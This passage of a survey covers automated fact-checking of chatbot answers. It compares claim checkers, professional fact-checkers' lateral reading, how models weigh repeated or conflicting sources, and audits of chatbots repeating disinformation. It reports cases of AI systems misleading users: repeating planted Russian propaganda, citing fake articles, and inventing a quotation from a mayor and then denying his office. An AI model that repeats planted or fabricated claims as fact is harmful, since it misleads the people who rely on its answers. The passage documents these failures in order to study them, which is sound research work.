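*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that breakdown by measuring how many unsupported claims each checker passed as supported. This is close to the false acceptance rate, although some unsupported claims may be true. The tests used two sets of answers. One came with VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, and the other was FaStFact-Bench, in which people had labelled the claims. The older search-based checkers used GPT-4.1, so they might do better with a current model.

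| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore set | Unsupported claims passed, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

SAFE ran by far the most searches and still accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims. On FaStFact-Bench, it accepted more of them than Claude Opus 4.8 did from memory. A checker can therefore agree with people on most facts and still miss most of the errors.

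EAVer replaces the fixed series of steps with one model that chooses each step. The model lists the claims in an answer, rates its confidence in each and groups those about the same person, thing or event. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note to judge all the group's claims. One search might settle several claims about the Strathan Bridge in Quillan's biography.

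Zheng and colleagues trained small open models to work this way on 1,447 examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing the correct verdicts. Before the training, Qwen3-8B passed about 89% of unsupported claims on both test sets. Afterwards, it balanced recognising supported and unsupported claims better than any other search-based checker, with scores of 73.4% and 74.1%. A second round of training, on pairs that differed only in their verdicts, reduced false passes further, from 38.5% to 34.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on the VeriFastScore set.

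Skipping searches is risky because the model then relies on its memory for claims in which it has high confidence. On the VeriFastScore set, EAVer judged 85.1% of these claims correctly, compared with 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lowest at medium confidence because half-familiar facts lead to broad queries, while unfamiliar names lead to precise ones. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

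The comparison also leaves out errors that a checker loses when it splits the answer into claims. It scores verdicts only on claims whose wording roughly matches a claim in the reference list, so a checker that dropped "steel" would not lose marks for letting it through. A separate score for finding the right claims, which penalises both missing and surplus ones, was 74.2% for EAVer on FaStFact-Bench and 56.8% for SAFE.

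### Keeping sentences whole with ElementCheck

Another way to avoid losing errors during splitting is to split less. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting can change a claim's meaning or remove the context needed to check it. ElementCheck keeps each sentence whole and draws a network of the people, things and dates that the sentence connects. The checker judges the whole sentence at once if the network is compact, or each connection separately if the network is long or in separate pieces. It then writes new claims for the connections it could not settle and searches again.

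The sentence about Quillan's resignation would therefore reach the checker with the word "after" intact. The checker could then detect the false suggestion, but it might still pass the sentence because every word is literally true.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on sentences from FaStFact-Bench. If we again treat "unsupported" as "false", their results give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

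| Version of ElementCheck | Unsupported sentences flagged | Supported sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no second search | 16.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search for any unclear sentence | 52.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search for complex sentences only | 56.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.1, second search for complex sentences only | 79.8% | 33.0% |

The second search, which used a new query about the part that remained unclear, more than tripled the detection rate. Giving the model twenty results from the first search instead of ten did not help, and without a second search, the extra results lowered the rate to 10.9%.

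GPT-5.1 caught many more errors than GPT-4o-mini but also wrongly flagged a third of the supported sentences. In a text where 10% of the sentences are unsupported, about 21% of the sentences it flagged would be unsupported, compared with 32% for GPT-4o-mini. Of the sentences it passed, 3.2% would be unsupported, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.1 would suit someone willing to follow up many false alarms to find more errors.

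ElementCheck had the highest average score across three test sets with each of five models. The score combines accuracy with the share of sentences checked. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead over SAFE was small (52.4% to 51.6%). On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, the two were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest. When they also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, which Google's orange highlight did not make clear, ElementCheck did better, with a balanced accuracy of 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%.

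### Tests of checks that the public has used

All these results come from research systems. The most direct evidence on a feature available to ordinary users is a test of Gemini's double-check on medical answers, reported in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026). In June 2024, the researchers asked Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, three times each. They ran the double-check on all 231 answers and compared the highlighted statements with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses in patient care. A medical student made the first assessment, and a pharmacist and a physician reviewed it.

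| Highlight | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 981 | 4 |
| Orange | 185 | 0 |

The double-check marked all four false statements green, so a patient who looked into every orange statement would have found no mistakes. It also marked 185 of the 1,166 true statements orange, a false alarm rate of 16%. Green was no more useful, since 99.6% of green statements were true, versus 99.7% of all the highlighted statements in the comparison.

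Four errors are too few to estimate a detection rate. A checker that catches half of all errors would miss all four one time in sixteen. The fact sheets also did not cover about 45% of the highlights, and the test did not assess the unmarked text as a separate group. The false alarm rate is based on much more data, but some of the orange highlights may only have meant that Google had found nothing relevant.

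*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested the same feature as a source of citations. People judged whether the linked passages supported Gemini's sentences, and found proper support for only 15.0% of them. Only links on green statements counted. The double-check therefore left users to find evidence for most of the text themselves. This result does not give a detection rate, because an unsupported sentence may still be true.

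Microsoft offers developers a related feature, groundedness correction, which looks for statements that do not match a supplied document and rewrites them. No published independent test appears to measure how many known errors it catches or how many true statements it changes.

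## How professional fact-checkers judge sources and how models compare

Checkers such as SAFE compare a claim with search results but have no step for finding out who published those results. Professional fact-checkers often begin with that step, as Wineburg and McGrew (2017) found in *Lateral Reading*. They watched 10 fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations use the web, and compared them with 10 academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford students. They included historians because historians learn to ask who wrote a document and why.

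Each participant worked on a laptop for about 45 minutes, using live websites and thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. Participants could follow links, open new tabs and search for anything. The paper describes three of the six tasks.

### What the participants had to find out

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American organisations with similar names. They had up to five minutes for each site and then said which was more reliable. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. Its article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group, although research shows that gay pupils are more likely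 to be bullied.

Another task concerned minimumwage.com, where an article argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Neither website discloses that Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, produces both. After five minutes, the researchers told participants who had not reached the institute's website that somebody else was paying for minimumwage.com, and gave them three more minutes to find out who.

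The third task had a single factual answer. Participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal bill, more than $1 million, for nine school students who had sued California over its teacher tenure rules in *Vergara v. California*. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded a group called Students Matter. For full marks, participants had to find his name in an established source, such as a major newspaper, and confirm it in another.

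| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the Academy more reliable | 10 of 10 | At most 5 of 10 | 5 of 25 |
| Time before leaving the College's article | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Traced the wage site to the PR firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Time taken to trace it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average mark for the lawsuit answer, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
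| Time taken to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The times are averages for the people who got that far. Two historians and nine students never left the College's article. Five historians would not choose between the two organisations, and 15 students chose the College.

### Leaving a site in order to judge it

One fact-checker assessed the College's article in less than two minutes. He spent eight seconds on it before searching for the organisation's name. On Wikipedia he read that it was a socially conservative group formed in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. He returned to the article after 80 seconds and noticed its advice that schools should not single out any group. He now took this as a coded reference to pupils such as gay children, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

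He was using lateral reading, which means judging a source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. Wineburg and McGrew call the broader habit "taking bearings", or finding out what kind of site it is before reading it closely. The fact-checkers always did this with the paediatric sites, while the historians did it about a quarter of the time and the students hardly at all.

The fact-checkers also showed click restraint, which means reading the search results before opening any of them. In the lawsuit task, one of them studied the results for nearly 20 seconds. She skipped the first three, all connected to Students Matter, as well as a site run by a teachers' union. She opened three news articles and the Wikipedia entry, found Welch's name on Wikipedia, and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. A student found the name 16 seconds sooner on the union's site and accepted it without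 commenting on who ran the site.

Lateral reading takes some skill at searching. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com, but typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

Most of the historians read the College's article closely, as they might read a document in an archive. This misled them because a website's owner controls everything on it. The article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, which seven of the ten historians mentioned. Two historians described the references as all journals, but four of the ten references were an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group. Even the journal references did not show that the article represented the research fairly. In the lawsuit task, another historian started with the primary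 source, as he had been trained to do, and spent nearly three of his five minutes on a court document that never mentioned Welch.

The study is small, and in Stanford's announcement Wineburg called its participants "the opposite of a random sample". Two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers, so a larger group might have narrowed the gap. In the lawsuit task, the only statistically significant difference that Wineburg and McGrew report is between fact-checkers and students. Participants also had to think aloud under a time limit, which is not how people usually use the web.

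The tasks tested judgement of sources more than of single facts. Two used websites with an agenda that a casual visitor might miss, which favoured people who look for agendas. In the only task with a single factual answer, the students were the fastest, and the one who used the union's site was right. Lateral reading could help a checker choose between a travel blog and a newspaper for the Bob Marley Museum's opening year. It would help much less if two reputable newspapers gave different years.

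### Teaching the method to students

Fact-checkers might do better because of their experience rather than their method. A classroom trial offers some evidence that other people can learn the method. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) followed 230 first-year students on a civics course at an American public university. Four instructors each taught lateral reading to some of their classes and the usual course to others. The 136 students in the lateral reading classes had six sessions on it and three online assignments.

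Before and after the lessons, the students judged how far to trust four pieces of online content, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant, and explained their reasons. They got the top mark for a problem if they searched beyond the original page and reached the right conclusion. Before the lessons, 7% of all the students got a top mark on at least one problem. Afterwards, 61% of the taught students did, and they averaged 1.07 top marks out of four, compared with 0.03 for the untaught students.

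The gain was large, but most answers still missed the top mark. The taught students did best on suspect news stories (44% got the top mark) and worst on problems about who had produced the evidence (14%), the skill needed to judge minimumwage.com. It is also hard to tell how much their judgement improved. Students who reached the right conclusion without searching could not get the top mark, so part of the difference between the groups reflects searching itself rather than better judgement. The final test came only weeks after the lessons, so the trial does not show whether the habit lasted.

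Before the lessons, the students said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any did so in the test. People's descriptions of their own checking are therefore poor evidence of what they do.

Edutopia describes a similar trial in school government classes, with six 50-minute lessons. Scores rose by 71% among pupils who had the lessons and 25% among those who did not, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

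### Whether models look up who is behind a page

Models can judge many news sites without looking anything up, because their training text included a lot about well-known outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites for accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old.

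The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. About half the sites in the test were unreliable. If only one in ten were, fewer than a quarter of the sites that Llama 4 Maverick rejected would be unreliable, even if it caught every unreliable one. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate some right-wing language with misinformation.

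In another test, the models received only a site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.77 and 0.79. Much of the models' apparent judgement must therefore have come from existing associations with the site's name.

Fact-checkers also rely on what they know about sources, so a model is not wrong to use memory. But unlike the models, fact-checkers look up sites they do not recognise. Memory is least useful for an obscure website with a respectable name, and the homepage adds only what its owner chose to put there.

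Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords to explain their ratings. The models gave words such as "transparency" and "local news" for reliable sites, and "conspiracy", "trump" and "biden" for unreliable ones. The researchers conclude that the models may rely on word associations rather than reasoning about evidence. The keywords support this only indirectly, because a model can give a reason that played no part in its rating.

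In another experiment, closer to a fact-checker's work, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria, read a site's homepage and up to two of its articles, and then rated the site. Fifty people without professional experience followed the same steps. On the 27 Italian sites both groups assessed, the agents identified all the unreliable ones but also rejected many reliable ones. The people's ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

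The agents usually ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, whereas the people often put it last. Loru and colleagues see the agents' ranking as closer to professional practice. But the criterion was how clearly a site declares who owns and funds it, and the agents had to judge that from the site's own pages. Minimumwage.com names the Employment Policies Institute as its parent, so it could have scored quite well. A fact-checker would then have searched for the institute, which the procedure did not allow the agents to do.

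### How chatbots choose results and when they stop

Public chatbots can run such searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found that when a chatbot searched several times for one answer, its queries became more specific about dates, places and names. This could mean that it was narrowing down the original question or that it had begun to investigate a source, for example by searching for "Employment Policies Institute funding". The measure therefore does not show how often chatbots read laterally.

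Each chatbot's search engine favours different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. The chatbots then cited only some of these results, from 2% for Grok to 34% for DeepSeek. The cited sites tended to rank higher on Tranco, a list of popular websites. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but popularity is a poor substitute for the fact-checkers' judgement, because Reddit is one of the most popular sites in the world and anyone can post there.

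A fact-checker can also skip a search result because of who published it. Simple search-based checkers cannot do this if a program opens a fixed number of top results for them, as the program in *CRITIC* did.

ChatGPT received an average of 43 results for each question it searched on, and Claude received 17, so the chatbots do not seem to stop searching because they have too little to read. The fact-checkers visited only about six sites before they reached a conclusion about minimumwage.com, stopping once they had used sources they trusted to trace it to a sponsor. The number of queries a chatbot runs does not show whether it stops for a similar reason.

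Models also differ in how often they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 questions to four models through the companies' developer services. GPT-5.3 used web search on 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The companies' instructions to their models explain part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini used web search on 634 questions with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3.

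Searching more did not always improve accuracy. On questions where each model chose to search, searching raised the factual accuracy of GPT-5.3's answers from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Grok and DeepSeek also improved, but Claude's score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Another model gave these scores, and its accuracy ratings were within one point of human ratings on only 67% of a sample of 30 answers. Claude's small drop may therefore mean little, but the results don't show that its frequent searching made its answers more accurate.

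### Prompts that imitate fact-checkers

*ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) was an early attempt to build lateral reading into a tool. A user pasted in a text, and an OpenAI model wrote five questions that a sceptical reader might ask about it. The tool searched Bing for each question, and the model used the top three results to write a short answer with citations. In the demonstration, one of the questions about a post claiming that vaccines contain microchips led to an answer debunking the claim.

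ReadProbe helped with one part of the fact-checkers' method, consulting other sources about a claim, but left out click restraint. The model had instructions to cite every page at least once, so even an unreliable page among the top three was supposed to appear in the answer. Zhang and Pradeep reported very positive feedback from a pilot, but said that only a larger study with a control group could show whether the tool helped people evaluate information.

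Mike Caulfield, who co-wrote the classroom study and whose teaching materials it used, has adapted his SIFT method for chatbots. SIFT stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. He has also published Deep Background, a set of instructions for investigating claims, which he demonstrated with Claude in July 2025.

In Caulfield's draft of "SIFT for AI", the user gives the chatbot a claim, then asks for the evidence for and against it. Checking the sources comes later. His *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* demonstrates this with a social media post that blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. When he pasted the post into Google's AI Mode, the first answer largely repeated the post's argument. He then asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league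 play?" The new answer also gave the company's side, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 over its 36-week season.

When he asked for the evidence straight away, without the post, the answer was no longer connected to the wider argument about community life and read more like advice on whether to go bowling. The first step therefore gave the model necessary context.

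This order differs from the Stanford fact-checkers', who found out about a source before relying on it. Caulfield says users can stop after the evidence step if little is at stake, but should look for better sources before sharing a claim. Many of the citations in his example were to Reddit, and he says he would want to trace the $60,000 figure. A user who stopped early would have a more balanced answer but wouldn't know whether its most striking number was true.

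### Whether errors come from stopping too soon

Caulfield argues that many apparent errors by chatbots with search are investigations that ended too soon. He reports that, in more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answers, and that asking for evidence was most useful for his purposes. But what he calls a "very minimal test" in September 2025 convinced him that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up.

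Saadat and Nemzer's tests are better evidence against asking a model "Are you sure?", at least for some models. But the tests used maths and reasoning problems, so they do not show how a chatbot with search would respond.

The evidence for Caulfield's preferred question is weaker. He ran the tests while working with Google on a course about searching, and he graded them with an automatic rater he had built. His post gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how much better the evidence question did than other neutral ones. If almost any follow-up helps, part of the benefit may come from giving the model more time and text to work with, as Caulfield suggests.

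Other research supports part of his argument. ElementCheck caught far more unsupported sentences when it ran a second search, though it also raised more false alarms. SAFE ran many searches but still accepted most unsupported claims. Another search seems to help much more when it addresses what is still uncertain than when it returns information similar to what was already found.

Caulfield also says a user does not need to know the right answer to ask good follow-up questions. That may be true, but his example drew on his expertise. He saw that the post's claim was about leagues rather than bowling in general, and he noticed that many of the sources were weak. A fairer test would use questions from ordinary people, fix the follow-ups in advance and count the answers that got worse as well as those that improved.

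His argument also gives little reason to trust automatic checks. A person using the chatbot may get from a wrong first answer to a right one by asking follow-up questions. An automatic checker marks claims without those questions, so if it stops searching too soon, the reader sees the wrong verdict.

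## What happens when the sources found are wrong or not independent

A checker can search thoroughly and still reach the wrong verdict if the pages it finds are wrong. A page's author may have made a mistake, the facts may have changed since it was written, or somebody may have written it to mislead. Several pages may agree only because they copied the same source. In each case the false claim matches the evidence, so the checker passes it.

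### Five pages from one report

Suppose a chatbot says that the imaginary Strathan Bridge opened in 1956. It opened in 1958, but a local newspaper printed the wrong year, and a travel guide, a blog, a quiz site and an online encyclopaedia copied it. The checker finds five pages that give 1956, all because of the newspaper's mistake.

Suppose the claim had an even chance of being true before the search, and an independently researched page is four times as likely to give 1956 if that year is right as if it is wrong. One such page raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Five would raise them to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But the four websites would have copied the newspaper whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

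Now suppose that the checker also finds the builder's records, which give 1958, and that such records are reliable enough to divide the odds by nine.

| Evidence found | Chance that 1956 is right, if the five pages are independent | Chance that 1956 is right, if four are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Five pages | 99.9% | 80% |
| Five pages and the builder's records | 99.1% | 31% |

A checker that counted the pages as independent would pass the claim almost without doubt, while one that noticed the copying would flag it.

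A copy can add some evidence if the person copying would have caught some errors. If the writer of each of the four websites would have rejected a wrong year one time in ten, their agreement would raise the probability that the year is right from 80% to 86%. A website whose writer had asked the bridge's owner would add much more evidence.

Well-regarded outlets can share an error too. In June 2025, a claim spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, judged it false and quoted a denial. But *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper that NewsGuard scores at 75 out of 100, and News.com.au, an Australian site with a perfect score, had both carried the claim, and chatbots treated it as fact. According to NewsGuard, chatbots usually reflect what is most widespread online rather than what is most accurate.

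### How models choose between conflicting sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this explanation on 13 downloadable models, all now fairly old. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subject did not exist, the model could not have learned the answer in training.

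The researchers first showed the model the tables without sources and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then named a source for each table and measured how much the probabilities changed. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. All of them favoured information with a source over information without one, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

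Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the two ends of the ranking, and strengthened the users' side in three ways.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points | Social media |
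| The same user's table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |

Showing one user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user with an identical table. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. The models therefore reacted mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. The five pages about the bridge would badly mislead a checker that reacted the same way.

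The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This helped, but usually did not restore the original order. The models' stated preferences also did not reliably match their choices. When the researchers asked them directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers were clearly opposite to their earlier choices between tables in 38 of 195 comparisons.

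Most models also chose a side when the tables gave them too little information to decide, even though "Can't be answered" was an option. OLMo-2 32B gave that option an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4% when the tables had no sources. A checker that rarely reports a conflict will seldom return a verdict of "not enough evidence".

Extra training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues trained the small Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7.

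The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the two versions were always equally plausible. A current reasoning model might notice that two tables are identical, but copies would be harder to spot on the web, where people reword what they copy.

### Pages written to mislead

People also publish pages to influence models' answers. In 2024, NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network of 167 websites with AI-written content. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 responses contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated the false story with a disclaimer. The chatbots debunked the story in 245 responses and refused to answer in 144. They did not identify sites with names like "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post" as propaganda fronts.

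A more recent test had better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR described 30 questions it had written with NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries that appear above search results, though these varied between products. Many people see such summaries when they look something up to check it.

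### Errors before and after a fact-check appears

A new falsehood is hardest to check while it is spreading, because nobody has published a correction yet. An August 2026 analysis by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, compared chatbots' answers before and after a correction appeared. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing their article. They asked again once the article was online.

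Full Fact reports 39 major errors identified in five months, 33 before publication and 6 after. A single error in this count might come from several models. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from these figures.

In five of the six later errors, a model repeated a false claim it had made before. Two Gemini models, for example, still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II mission, while another Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to correct themselves. The sixth error was new. Grok had invented a quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After the fact-check, it withdrew the quotation but claimed that he was not the mayor.

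Other corrections worked fully. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window changed its answer after a fact-check appeared. The fact-check gave these models the evidence they had lacked, so the same checker can fail and then succeed a few days later without any change to the model.

A search can lead a model directly to bad evidence. Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

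Of the 33 errors that came before publication, 27 were about pictures or videos, such as footage from the wrong country or an AI-generated scene that a model took for a photograph. These errors are weaker evidence of how a checker would handle a written claim. OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images, and that Full Fact had used a service for developers rather than the ordinary ChatGPT.

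Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were available, so the retest does not show how the website would have answered on the day a claim began to spread.

### Pages that used to be right

An outdated page is harder to spot than a fake one, because its publisher may be reliable and its content was once true. When a rule changes, the old version may appear on many more pages than the new one, so a checker that follows the majority will choose the old rule.

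Full Fact found this problem in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its AI benchmark. Staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

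Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. However, chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, such as a policy or figure that had since changed. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Even an official, current and correct page can be the wrong evidence for a reader in Scotland if its rules apply only elsewhere in the UK.

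Asking daily would produce up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they would cover only 22 questions. The benchmark therefore measures how much answers vary from day to day better than it measures how often chatbots are wrong in general. That variation matters for a self-check because a user who runs the check once sees only one of the possible verdicts.

Other tests give specific examples. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked how to calculate capital gains tax and got rates from Copilot and Google's AI Overviews that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent people looking for lost pensions to a service that no longer existed. In an example from a broadcasters' study quoted on the blog Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, an assistant answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article almost 20 years old. (A model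 can also give a stale answer when it has current evidence in front of it, which is a failure of reading rather than of searching.)

### What large audits of news answers have found

That broadcasters' study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. An answer can have a sourcing problem even when its source is correct, so the 31% does not measure how many answers relied on incorrect sources.

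NewsGuard's regular audits come closer to measuring that, because they test whether chatbots repeat specific false claims from the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May but releases the results only on request.

The older figures are hard to compare with one another. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots had gained web access in the meantime and were declining fewer questions. Both changes made them more useful and accurate for some questions but also led them to spread more misinformation. Part of the rise may therefore come from false stories that chatbots would once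 have declined to discuss.

The rates also vary widely. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the combined rate of false claims and refusals was 25%, down from 40% in June. The 2026 audits used only ten claims each, so one or two unusually convincing falsehoods could change the result.

Comparing languages is more informative, because the claims stay the same. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China, which they repeated 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a second audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims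 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of that gap came from refusals, which leave the user uninformed but do not confirm the falsehood.

Some of the most striking figures count several kinds of fault together. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the 2026 American midterm elections is materially flawed. Flawed answers include those with factual errors, those with a clear partisan lean, and those that cite a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if the cited statement is true. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) repeats an older figure, apparently from a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which ChatGPT Search failed completely on 57% of queries. The test included articles from publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI, so those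 deals had not ensured that ChatGPT retrieved the articles correctly.

### Checking the source as a separate step

One remedy is to make the checker investigate each source after finding the evidence and before judging the claim. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, calls this step source criticism. Automated fact-checking has traditionally left it out. The checker would also search for information about the publisher and give the results to the model along with the page, which is an automatic form of lateral reading.

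Schlichtkrull tested how much such information helps. In 60 fictional cases, 19 models each received a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for a user. In some runs, the model also received a fact-check of the document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that five of the models included in their summaries.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
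|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. This may be because a fact-check leaves the model with two conflicting texts, while a warning indicates which one to distrust.

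These results show what a model can do with a good warning, but a real checker would have to find the information for that warning itself, and there may be none about a new website. All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show how often a model would wrongly reject a reliable document, which matters because the models Loru and colleagues tested rejected many reliable news sites. Investigating every source also takes time and money, and Schlichtkrull suggests first choosing which claims are worth the effort.

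Existing fact-checks take less work to use, and they can help because misleading claims often return. Researchers usually bar automatic checkers from using them in tests, because a fact-check may not exist when a claim first appears, but Schlichtkrull sees no reason for a working system to ignore them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models received summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best setup scored 0.90 on macro F1, an average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. As Full Fact's trial showed, though, a person has to check the claim before a system can use the fact-check.

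### Ratings and restricted lists

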